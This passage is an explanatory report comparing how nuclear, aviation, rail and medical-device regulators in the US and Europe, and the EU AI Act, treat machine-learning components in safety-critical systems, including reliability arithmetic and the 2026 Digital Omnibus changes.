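Most of these gaps concern the people and procedures around a component. The sixth covers the difficulty that has occupied aviation and rail, and the finding that existing rules are flexible enough does not resolve it. The NRC's rules do not prohibit a neural network, but an applicant would still have to find evidence to satisfy them.

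The institute recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the checking of computations and predictions. It also suggested a pilot programme and a review of other agencies' work. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* names the FDA and the FAA as possible models to follow.

An NRC working group then compared nine ways forward. Dennis reports that it preferred guidance, from an internal desk guide to a single regulatory guide on AI. It considered writing new regulations, relying on industry AI standards and making no changes less desirable, so it did not treat "generally sufficient" as a reason to do nothing. Dennis explains that existing AI standards do not readily address the gaps the analysis found. In aviation, by contrast, EASA needs an industry standard, ED-324, to complete its own rules.

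Since autumn 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" on its website with "super intelligence", or "SI". The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September requires the new term and that both terms refer to the same technologies. A project on "SI" may therefore be a program that sorts event reports, as in the American contribution to a joint study with French and German nuclear safety bodies. At a workshop on 15 September 2026, the NRC discussed its own uses of AI as well as regulatory and technical questions about the industry's use of it.

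### Changing a plant without asking first

Some learned components reach American plants without any decision by the NRC. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.59, lets an operator change its plant or procedures without prior approval if the change passes a set of tests. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change alters the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

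- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the plant's safety report already analyses
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
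- depart from a calculation method that the safety report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The operator keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Changes that do not affect anything described in the safety report need no such evaluation, so the NRC may never hear of them individually.

| Possible change | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model predicts when an office ventilation fan will need repair | No amendment | The fan plays no part in the safety report |
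| A network suggests a fuel arrangement, and engineers check it with the approved method | No amendment for the network | The approved method still supplies the safety calculation |
| A network replaces the approved method for calculating how close the fuel is to overheating | Amendment | The operator would depart from a method in the safety report |
| A network replaces the circuits that trip the reactor | Amendment | All channels could now fail together, a result that the safety report may not cover |

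The third change is more than theoretical. The September 2025 agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes an international benchmark of machine learning methods for predicting critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water suddenly stops cooling the fuel well. Another talk, by the software company Nuclearn, covered AI that helps with 50.59 paperwork. A plant could use a language model to help judge whether a change needs the regulator's approval, although the operator remains responsible for the answer.

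Unlike the FDA's change control plans, 50.59 lets the operator make changes that the regulator has not authorised in advance. This gives the operator more freedom with minor equipment but almost none with a learned component in a safety system, because the operator would have to show that the component barely increased the risk of malfunction.

### When a monitor becomes part of the safety argument

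In a 2023 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues found that any use of AI at nuclear plants focused on applications that were not safety-related. Americans use "safety-related" for equipment that must work in an accident, while the British use it for equipment of secondary importance. Companies at the NRC's 2024 workshop described tools for predicting equipment failures, managing the reactor core and improving documents.

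The boundary between learned systems and the safety function is not always clear. The NRC has been working with the Argonne and Sandia national laboratories on a tabletop study of machine learning for condition monitoring, in which researchers work through a safety analysis of a proposed use. A condition-monitoring model learns how a pump's vibration, temperature and flow normally vary together, and raises an alarm when the readings no longer fit that pattern. If the plant's staff keep testing the pump on the usual schedule, a poor model does little harm. If the operator uses the model to justify testing less often, the pump's reliability starts to depend on the model.

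Consider an emergency pump that normally stands idle and can develop a hidden fault. If faults occur at a rate *r* per hour and staff test the pump every *T* hours, a fault lasts on average half the interval before someone finds it, so the pump is out of action for a fraction of about *rT*/2 of the time. With an illustrative rate of one fault in 100,000 hours, testing every three months gives about 1.1%, and testing once a year gives about 4.4%. Now suppose that a monitor catches a share *d* of faults as they develop, and that staff repair them at once. The fraction becomes

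(1 − *d*)*rT*/2.

To test once a year and keep the pump as available as before, the operator needs *d* to be at least 75%. That is a modest requirement for a learned component. As with IDx-DR, 11 detections without a miss would be enough to support it, but at this failure rate a single pump would take more than a century to produce 11 faults. The operator would have to combine data from many similar pumps or create faults artificially, which explains the call in the gap analysis for guidance on rare events and data quality.

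Dennis expects the tabletop study to give the NRC options for evaluating various uses. Dennis also cites two earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning as a guide to what the agency should ask of modern applications.

### The joint paper and the British sandbox

In September 2024, the NRC, ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Its principles do not bind applicants. It advises containing AI in modules separable from the rest of a system. Engineers can then apply existing rules to everything outside the module, and replace or switch off the module without redesigning the plant. Littlewood and colleagues gave similar advice about ordinary software in 1998, calling for much stronger isolation between the most critical functions and everything else.

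Separation protects the plant only if the other parts can tolerate a wrong answer from the module. If a network recommends the temperature at which the reactor should shut down, conventional code could accept the recommendation only when it is lower than a fixed limit. A bad answer could then cause a needless shutdown but could not prevent a necessary one. However, operators are more likely to want a network that can raise the limit. Welbourne notes that calculated limits are attractive because simpler methods leave excessive safety margins, and a network that could only add to those margins would have little commercial value.

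ONR has also used a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which a regulator and developers work through possible uses without a formal application. According to Lamb, American companies at the 2024 workshop asked the NRC to consider sandboxes, particularly for safety-related AI. Collins Aerospace and the FAA learned in much the same way from the cruise-altitude network, but they had a real product and ended with an agreed method. A sandbox is cheaper and carries no risk to a plant, but it does not commit the regulator to accepting anything.

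### Have regulators refused?

The absence of learned components from safety systems is weak evidence about what regulators would decide. If regulators had refused them, there would be rejected or withdrawn applications. But there seems to be no public record of anyone asking to put a learned component in a reactor protection system, and neither the NRC nor ONR appears to publish a count of applications to use them in safety systems.

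Developers have little reason to seek approval for machine learning in the shutdown function. The function mainly compares signals with limits and counts votes, and Welbourne estimates that about 80 conventional logic diagrams can describe the protection of a pressurised water reactor. Engineers can write these rules down, unlike those for spotting people on a railway line, and the resulting program is far easier to justify than a neural network. An operator would gain little from using a network, and the safety case would probably be at least as hard to make as Sizewell B's.

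Some demand does exist, and uncertainty about the rules probably suppresses part of it. The companies that asked for sandboxes had safety-related uses in mind. Dennis acknowledges that, without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. Muhlheim and colleagues note that a tool does not help a company if the regulator will not approve its use. They restrict their study to uses that are not safety-related, partly because regulators had not yet established a framework for safety-related ones. As in rail, the prospect of a long argument may keep companies from applying.

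Demand for learned systems may grow with new reactors that need few or no operators. Speakers at the 2025 workshop discussed autonomous operation of advanced reactors, and the gap analysis has a category for it. Operators handle situations that nobody has written rules for, so replacing them raises the same difficulty as replacing a train driver.

A developer could use a learned component to run such a reactor from day to day and leave shutdown to a conventional protection system with a diverse backup. Regulators would then want to know how often the learned component's mistakes placed demands on the protection system, since Littlewood and colleagues say that a safety case must show that control failures do not cause too many demands. If the protection system fails on one demand in ten million, and the plant is allowed one unprotected fault in a million years, it can tolerate ten demands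 a year from all causes. A learned controller that caused one demand a year would account for a tenth of that limit. Its developer could measure that rate on a simulator within weeks, but the calculation holds only if the controller's mistakes do not produce the kinds of demand that the protection system handles worst.

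## The EU AI Act: which sectors kept their own procedures

The EU AI Act's requirements for learned components apply directly to medical devices, while aviation and rail kept their own procedures. The requirements will apply in those two sectors only when the European Commission, the EU's executive, next writes their rules. Nuclear plants are in neither group. Legislators changed this division in July 2026 and are now debating whether to move medical devices into the group with aviation and rail.

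### The two lists in Annex I

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, its heaviest obligations concern "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a learned component is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check data quality, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, inform users and make human oversight possible. They also have to achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

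The amended *Annex I*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has two sections. Section A lists 11 laws on products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Section B lists nine, including laws on cars, marine equipment, rail, civil aviation and, since July 2026, machinery.

| Sector | Place in the Act | How the requirements reach it | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
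| Medical devices | Annex I, Section A | Directly, within the existing device assessment | 2 August 2028 | Notified bodies |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section B | The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law | 2 August 2028 | Whoever checks under machinery law |
| Aviation and rail | Annex I, Section B | The Commission must take them into account when it next writes the sector's rules | None | Aviation and rail authorities |
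| Nuclear plants | Not in Annex I | Possibly through Annex III, a list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | The developer, alongside the nuclear regulator |

The original division largely followed the way each sector approves products. Under the Section A laws, a manufacturer declares that its product complies. For riskier products, a notified body (a testing organisation designated by a government) checks this first. The AI Act works in the same way, so legislators could add its requirements to those checks. In most Section B sectors, a public authority approves the product. In *Recital 49* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), legislators explain that they wanted to respect each sector's technical specifics and not interfere with its existing authorities.

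### Medical devices: one assessment, more requirements

Under European device law, a company that wants to sell retinal screening software like IDx-DR already has to convince a notified body that the software is safe and performs as claimed. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds the Act's high-risk requirements to that assessment, so the notified body would also check, for example, whether the training images met the Act's quality criteria and whether the software keeps logs.

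The company therefore goes through one assessment, but it must meet two sets of requirements and needs a notified body qualified to check both. Under the Act, notified bodies need a separate designation for AI. To avoid a shortage, legislators decided in 2026 that bodies already designated under a Section A law can assess high-risk AI in the meantime if they meet certain conditions. These bodies have until late January 2028 to apply for the AI designation.

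Some Section A laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that officially count as evidence of compliance. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still skip it, but only if it also follows harmonised standards or official specifications covering all of the Act's high-risk requirements. Standards bodies are late in producing the harmonised standards for the Act.

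### Aviation: how Article 108 works

Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the Act. The classification rule, a new provision on testing and the final articles still apply, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the developer's other duties do not. Of the final articles, 102 to 110 amend other EU laws, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* contains the amendments for aviation.

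Article 108 inserts nearly the same sentence into six articles of the EU's main aviation regulation. These articles let the Commission adopt detailed rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft. The sentence concerns new rules on AI systems that are safety components, and provides that the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". For a runway detector, this works in four steps:

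1. Since 27 July 2026, the sentence has been part of the airworthiness articles of the aviation regulation. The detector's developer has no new duty yet.
2. The Commission adopts new airworthiness rules that cover AI, such as an amendment to the regulation on certifying new aircraft designs. It must consider the Act's requirements when it does so.
3. EASA publishes specifications and means of compliance that turn the rules into evidence an applicant can produce.
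4. The developer shows EASA that the detector complies, and no notified body takes part.

"Taken into account" is weaker than "apply". The Commission would probably meet its duty if it considered the requirement for automatic logs and concluded that existing flight recorders were good enough. Step 2 also has no deadline, but EASA's 2025 proposal (NPA 2025-07) already responds to the Act.

Annex I covers the aviation regulation only for uncrewed aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely. A runway detector on an airliner is therefore not a high-risk product under Annex I, while the same detector on a drone could be. This makes little difference, because Article 108 refers to safety components in general, and the Act's definition of that term does not depend on Annex I. New airworthiness rules would have to take the Act's requirements into account for both aircraft.

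In its plan for new rules, EASA treated aerodromes as an additional area that the original Article 108 did not cover. In July 2026, legislators added the same sentence to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, on crew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

### Rail: one sentence and a new way to test

The rail counterpart, in the European Commission's *Article 106*, adds one sentence to the directive on rail interoperability. That sentence applies when the Commission writes the technical specifications that trains and track must meet across the EU. It does not bind CENELEC, so it does not affect the advice against machine learning in EN 50716.

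A 2026 change could matter more to rail. The Commission must now ask the European standards organisations, including CENELEC, for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I laws together. This request might produce an accepted standard for verifying machine learning, which rail lacks.

Legislators also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products before approval. A state that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The developer must agree a test plan with the responsible authority, and infrastructure managers must cooperate. The developer of an obstacle detector could use this to record how its system behaves in ordinary traffic, but it would still have to stage most of its tests because real obstacles are rare.

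### Where nuclear plants fall

Annex I contains no nuclear safety law. Nuclear regulation in the EU rests on national regulators and a separate treaty, Euratom. However, Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. This entry does not mention nuclear plants, but it might cover a machine learning safety component in a power reactor.

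If Annex III of the EU AI Act covers machine learning in a nuclear reactor, the reactor's developer would assess its own compliance with the Act from December 2027, because only the biometric systems in Annex III can require a notified body. The nuclear regulator would still judge the safety case. The Act specifies how its requirements enter the aviation and rail sectors' own rules, but it has no such provision for nuclear power, so a developer could face two separate sets of requirements.

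For now this matters only for borderline cases, such as a pump monitor that an operator uses to justify testing the pump less often. Under the definition adopted in 2026, AI that only optimises performance is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A monitor that missed a fault in an emergency pump could well count as a safety component.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

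In 2025, before most of the Act applied, the Commission proposed amending it. It had found that standards and national authorities were behind schedule and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April 2026. They reached one in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council of member state governments on 29 June. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* by ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport.

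The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the high-risk requirements by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for products under Annex I, to 2 August 2028.

A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a product model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This gives medical device makers a further reason not to update their software, even when its performance is deteriorating, because a company that retrained its network to correct for drift would have to consider whether it had made a significant change.

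Legislators also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, on stricter terms than those for aviation and rail. The Commission must amend machinery law to reflect the Act's requirements, and the amendments must apply by 2 August 2028. They must also cover quality management, incident reporting and monitoring after sale, which Article 108 does not include.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit individual requirements of the Act where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. For example, device law already requires risk management, so the Commission might decide that device makers need not meet the Act's risk management requirement separately. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits.

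### The proposal to move medical devices

The Commission had also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law, so the final text did not settle the matter. Parliament's public health committee has since approved revisions that largely keep the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (25 November 2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on the reform's final text. As of 5 December 2026, medical devices are still in Section A.

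The strongest opposition comes from organisations that test products. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies that charge for these assessments, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. But the two changes do reinforce each other, because Article 6(1) covers only products that need an outside assessment. If fewer devices needed one, fewer would count as high-risk, even if device law stayed in Section A.

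### Expertise and double regulation

Supporters of sector control argue that a general law cannot set the right level of safety, because only someone who knows the product can choose it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy because no single figure would suit every product. The FDA accepted that IDx-DR misses about one patient in eight, whereas aviation software at DAL C is allowed to fail about once in 100,000 hours. The argument is weaker for requirements that differ much less between sectors, such as keeping records of training data.

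The other main argument is about duplication. A lawyer's analysis, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026), lists the removal of double regulation among the main points of the May deal. Speakers at an industry conference called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. German industry associations, including the medical technology association BVMed, took positions on the omnibus, and Elektroniknet's *Wo es regulatorisch gerade (und immer noch) hakt* describes the EU as easing the burden on manufacturers.

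There is less duplication than there seems to be, because a Section A product goes through one assessment. Legislators also state in the omnibus that the Act's requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complement sector law without repeating it. The duplication is a burden mainly while standards and qualified notified bodies are scarce. Moving a sector to Section B avoids that shortage, but so does postponing the deadline, which legislators have already done.

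Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the Act too demanding on high-risk systems but calls the omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks it mainly gives more time.

### Uneven protection and delay

Trade unions object to the treatment of machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) take the European Trade Union Confederation's side and describe a forklift whose emergency brake never engages because its AI fails to recognise a worker. They argue that the move leaves workers' safeguards unsettled until August 2028. They also fear that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking.

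Under the definition as adopted, the forklift's braking system would qualify, because its purpose is to prevent injuries and its failure would endanger people. Moving machinery out of Section A also causes no delay by itself, since machinery there would have had to meet the requirements from the same date. The remaining risk is that the Commission could miss its deadline for amending machinery law. The requirements for Section A products will apply in August 2028 regardless, but forklifts will have no equivalent AI requirements until the Commission makes that amendment.

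Protection also varies between products that use the same technology. A company could sell the same camera system for recognising people to makers of cable cars, forklifts and trains. Cable cars are in Section A, so the Act's requirements would apply directly if the camera were a high-risk component. For forklifts, the requirements would apply only after the Commission's amendments, and for trains only after the next relevant revision of the rail specifications, for which the Act sets no deadline.

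Leaving the details to the sector works best where the sector already has expertise, as aviation did when the Act entered into force. Rail has much less expertise, and Article 106 sets no deadline for developing it.

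## What determines whether a regime accepts or refuses

Regulators in the four sectors face the same technical problem but have taken different positions on it. Seven explanations are plausible, and each can be partly tested against the cases. The table gives each regime's position in December 2026.

| Regime | Highest criticality open to a learned component | Instrument | Who wrote it | Evidence accepted | Fallback if the component fails |
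|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | DAL D settled for one function, DAL C under review, no formal ceiling | Issue paper | The FAA with one applicant | Tests of the frozen network and the usual DAL D evidence | The pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice |
| European aviation | DAL C, with no known approval yet | Special condition and concept paper | EASA, after joint studies with industry | Learning assurance, including tests on unseen data | The pilot, a runtime monitor or a conventional backup |
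| US medical devices | Class III, though nearly all are class II | 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval | Congress and the FDA | Performance on patients or stored images, though some makers submit no clinical study | A clinician or a later test |
| European rail | Basic integrity, with advice against use at SIL 1 to 4 | EN 50716 | A CENELEC committee | Undefined at SIL 1 to 4, where an assessor judges the developer's case | The driver, plus automatic protection for speed and signals |
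| Nuclear power (US and Britain) | Equipment outside the safety functions, no formal ceiling | General safety rules and the plant's licence | Lawmakers, the NRC and ONR | For a safety function, several separate lines of argument | A diverse backup |

EASA has a stated limit on machine learning, and CENELEC advises against using it. But there seems to be no public record of a rail or nuclear power authority rejecting a safety function that uses machine learning, so an explanation for those sectors must also cover why nobody applied.

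### Can testing settle the question?

A regulator can rely on test results if the developer can run enough tests. The 3/*n* rule gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence, except for retinal screening, where the rule's estimate is slightly too high and the exact number is 11. The figure for railway obstacles assumes that a train meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours and that the model's errors may account for up to half of the failures SIL 1 allows.

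| Function | Target | Tests without a failure | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | Misses under 25% of cases | 11 patients with the disease | The FDA authorised it |
| Railway obstacle detection at SIL 1 | Misses under 1 in 200 | 600 obstacles | CENELEC advises against it |
| Reactor shutdown, British reliability claim | Fails on under 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 simulated demands | No known application |
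| Cruise altitude advice at DAL D | Under 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | The FAA agreed a method |
| Air traffic detection at DAL C | Under 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | The FAA and EASA are reviewing it |
| Any function at DAL B | Under 1 failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | EASA refuses it for now |

Regulators do not appear to have accepted any learned component whose target would take an impractical number of tests to demonstrate. But obstacle detection at SIL 1 and reactor shutdown need no more tests than cruise advice, and no learned component appears to perform either. Feasible testing therefore seems necessary for acceptance but not sufficient. Regulators also do not always require tests that a maker could feasibly run, since the FDA has cleared many devices without a clinical performance study.

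### How bad an error is, and who can catch it

EASA told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output.

Most of the accepted components fit this rule. Pilots can ignore Collins's altitude advice, people had already read every slide that PAPNET rechecked, and a radiologist usually looks at the same scan as the software. IDx-DR fits less easily because no clinician reads its images. Its patients are protected mainly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for a later screening to find it. If misses were independent, a second screening would reduce the share of undetected cases from about 13% to 1.6%, but the same software may well miss the same eye twice. When a train approaches a person on the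 track, there is no time for a second test, and the train's automatic protection system has no information about the person.

A component's risk depends on how many of its errors go on to cause harm, but regulators give backups only limited credit for preventing that harm. With full credit, reactor shutdown should be fairly open to learned components, because a plant like Sizewell B has a second shutdown system built on different principles. The sociologist John Downer argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that calculations about redundancy contain ambiguities that make their predictions imperfect. For example, a jetliner can fly with one engine out, but birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

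Severity and the chance of recovery together explain every acceptance in the table and EASA's ceiling. They do not explain why CENELEC advises against machine learning at SIL 1, where the consequences are milder or other safeguards exist.

### Whether a conventional method would do

Developers mostly use machine learning for tasks where engineers cannot write explicit rules. At an industry panel reported by Evans, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation said that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use it: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. The other functions use classical methods. Likewise, conventional logic handles reactor shutdown well, so nobody has a strong reason to use a neural network for it.

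However, applicants do not win approval just because no conventional method exists. Nobody can write explicit rules for software to spot a fallen tree from a train, yet CENELEC's advice still applies. An existing method can even help an applicant, as it did when Collins had an algorithm to check its neural network against.

A medical device has a stronger case when the existing alternative is poor, because the FDA weighs benefits against risks and treats finding cases that would otherwise go undetected as a benefit. Aviation's failure limits stay the same however badly the current method performs. European rail law lies in between, because it allows a looser target if the country's existing level of safety does not fall.

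### Who writes the rules, and in what form

American aviation law often lets an applicant show compliance "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator". In a panel discussion, Jon Damush of uAvionix called this phrase a skeleton key for new technology. Such a rule lets the developer propose a method, and the regulator has to respond to it. A list of techniques, like the one in EN 50716, puts a developer who wants to use machine learning at a disadvantage from the start.

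That difference helps explain why aviation has projects under review and rail does not, but it does not determine the outcome. The NRC's rules also leave room for new methods, yet no learned component appears to perform a safety function in an American reactor. EASA works under outcome-based law but has still set a ceiling on the use of machine learning. IEC 61508, on which the rail tables are based, also lists techniques but makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1.

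Whether a regulator or a committee writes the details also seems to matter little. EASA set its limit at DAL C, and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee chose the same limit for ED-324. Regulators take part in the committee, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, so the two choices are not independent.

Committees that work by consensus leave a gap when their members cannot agree, and developers at DAL A and B have no industry guidance. The FAA can fill a gap by reaching an agreement with a single applicant. Committee members may also bring the caution of established companies, and EUROCAE lists one chair from Airbus and another from Thales. But those companies may want to sell products with learned components, so their influence could make committees either more or less cautious.

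### How many applicants press

The number of applicants matches the pattern of acceptance and refusal better than most other explanations. The FDA's list of AI devices has more than 1,600 entries, aviation has a handful of known projects, and nobody seems to have applied for approval of a learned safety function in rail or nuclear power.

However, acceptance or refusal also affects the conditions that led to it. Each FDA clearance can serve as a predicate, which makes later applications easier, whereas Collins's issue paper is private and does little to help its competitors. In rail, the lack of an accepted method and the lack of projects reinforce each other.

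Regulators have also accepted new uses that had few applicants. PAPNET, IDx-DR and Collins's network were each among the first of their kind, and the companies behind them had a reason to pay for the work needed to gain acceptance. Wes Ryan, formerly of the FAA, told the panel that synthetic vision and enhanced flight cameras appeared first in business aviation, where operators had the incentive and the money to invest in certification. Ryan expects machine learning to follow the same course.

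How safety-critical a task is also affects which systems developers offer. EASA held a competition for AI systems in September 2026 and chose ten finalists from 50 submissions. Of the three that AVweb describes, one helps pilots compare options, one analyses safety reports and one supports certification engineers. Developers seem to be offering systems that leave a person in charge, which are also the ones most likely to win approval.

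### Whom a regulator is blamed for harming

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a product that hurts people or by keeping out one that would have helped them. If the public blames it mainly for bad approvals, it has a reason to refuse.

The best-known work on how public standing affects a regulator is *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA's drug regulation by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, says the agency's reputation for competence and vigilance has been the main source of its power and also one of its ultimate constraints. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter says the public trusts the FDA because people believe it has kept them safe and generally gets things right. The agency also has other audiences, and the outline of an earlier draft of the book, Carpenter (2007),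 has chapters on its standing with the public and Congress, on the courts, and on medical research.

For learned components, this suggests that medicine should be the most open sector, because the people harmed by delay can complain or have advocates. If a patient loses their sight for lack of screening, a doctor and perhaps a patients' group can speak up. Critics of strict rules also press the FDA, as they did before it relaxed its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. Hardly anyone blames a nuclear regulator for the lack of a neural network in a reactor's shutdown system. In aviation, some of the pressure is for more caution. Halldale reports that the European Cockpit Association insists that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of control or understanding.

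Agency reputation helps explain why medicine differs from the other three sectors, but does little to explain how those three differ from each other. It also doesn't easily explain why the FDA normally requires clinical trials for a new drug but clears most new devices by comparison with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The same agency, with the same public reputation, applies both standards, so the different statutes for drugs and devices must account for much of the gap. Carpenter's history covers drug regulation, and its lessons may not fully apply to devices.

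*Drug Kingpin*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praises the book's scholarship but finds it less useful on what motivates regulators. *Regulating by Repute*, a review essay, contrasts the book with the theory that industries capture their regulators, which would predict that agencies accept what established companies want. Reputation can also explain too much after the fact, since an agency protecting its image could refuse a product to avoid a disaster or approve it to avoid looking obstructive.

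The FDA's recent loss of staff may further test whether a reputation for expertise restrains the agency. If it does, the FDA's decisions should change as that reputation weakens. A former employee of its drug centre, writing in Asterisk after many colleagues had left, quotes a former commissioner's remark that the agency "as we've known it is finished". The departures cannot explain the FDA's openness to learned components, because it approved PAPNET in 1995, long before them.

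### Matched comparisons

The explanations overlap so much that it helps to compare cases that differ in only a few respects.

PilotEye allows a nearly direct comparison of the FAA and EASA, because both are reviewing the same detector. Five years after the application, neither appears to have certified it. The FAA works project by project, while EASA publishes its objectives. This difference affects how much outsiders can learn in advance, but so far it has had little visible effect on the outcome.

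Rail's SIL 1 and aviation's DAL C share a failure limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. EASA will consider a learned component at this level, whereas CENELEC advises against one. This difference is the clearest sign that acceptance depends on more than criticality. The most likely other factors are the form of the rail standard and aviation's experience with applicants. The comparison is imperfect because aviation grades a failure by its effect, while a SIL can also reflect how much other safeguards reduce the risk. A SIL 1 function could therefore belong to a system that protects many lives.

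Comparing high- and low-criticality uses within a single regime holds the agency, the law and the industry constant. EASA accepts applications at DAL C and refuses them at DAL A and B. An American nuclear operator can use a model for minor equipment without asking the NRC, but not in the circuits that trip the reactor. At the FAA, Collins's DAL D network reached an agreed method in little more than a year, while PilotEye, at DAL C, has been waiting for five years. The FAA comparison is weaker because PilotEye also lacks an algorithm to check its answers against.

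| Criticality | Aviation | US medical devices | European rail | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The FAA has agreed a method at DAL D | Makers can sell most class I devices without review | CENELEC is neutral | Operators can make many changes without asking |
| Middle | EASA and the FAA are considering DAL C | The FDA has cleared well over 1,000 class II devices | CENELEC advises against use at SIL 1 | Operators may need a licence amendment |
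| High | EASA refuses DAL A and B, and the FAA has no agreed method | The FDA has approved a few class III devices | CENELEC advises against use at SIL 3 and 4 | No known application |

Regulators in all four sectors can accept learned components where criticality is low, but such components are rare or absent where it is high. Criticality therefore explains more of the overall pattern than sector does. The sectors differ most at intermediate criticality, where the evidence is difficult but possible to get.

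The FDA's classes and aviation's levels are only roughly comparable. The classes reflect risk and how well general or special controls can manage it, while the levels reflect the effect of a failure. The FDA has also approved few class III devices of any kind compared with class II, so the small number with learned components does not show reluctance to accept machine learning.

Sector also influences the criticality level, partly through the choice of benchmark. The FDA accepted that IDx-DR would miss some cases partly because the alternative was often no examination. A rail authority might assign an obstacle detector a lower safety integrity level (SIL) if it compared the detector with a tired human driver than if it started from an absolute limit.

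Few regulators treat today's limits as permanent. In July 2026, the FAA published research by GE Aerospace and its partners, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), on how developers might argue for a learned component at the highest design assurance level (DAL A), though publication is not approval. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a study that presents aviation's practice of starting with non-critical uses as a measured way to adopt AI safety standards. On that view, learned components enter less critical uses first, and experience there supports the case for more critical ones.

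### Downer on experience with stable designs

Downer's explanation of how aviation became safe bears on whether such a progression can work. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts from the fact that nobody can run a critical system long enough to test it directly. Engineers instead test its parts and combine the results, assuming, for instance, that two independent parts that each fail once in 10,000 trials will fail together once in 100 million.

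Downer argues that testing cannot justify confidence in extremely low failure rates, because a test always differs from reality in ways that may matter. For instance, the FAA checks jet engines by firing freshly killed birds into them, since thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still dispute what type of bird to use, how many, and at what speed. A small mismatch is harmless if the target is one failure in 100, but it can invalidate a claim of one in a billion.

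Jetliners nevertheless turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer argues that regulators in practice judge a new aircraft by the record of its predecessors. Manufacturers change designs slowly and wait until new technology has proved reliable elsewhere, usually in military aircraft. They also learn from accidents. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because of stress around their rectangular windows, and airliners have had rounded windows since. Judging aircraft by their predecessors works only if designs stay similar enough for old lessons to apply.

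Concorde had few predecessors. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash. Downer cites an estimate that someone taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash, or about one death in 10 million flights. Concorde's rate was 200 times higher. A rate based on one crash is very uncertain, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about one in two million flights, is five times the airline rate.

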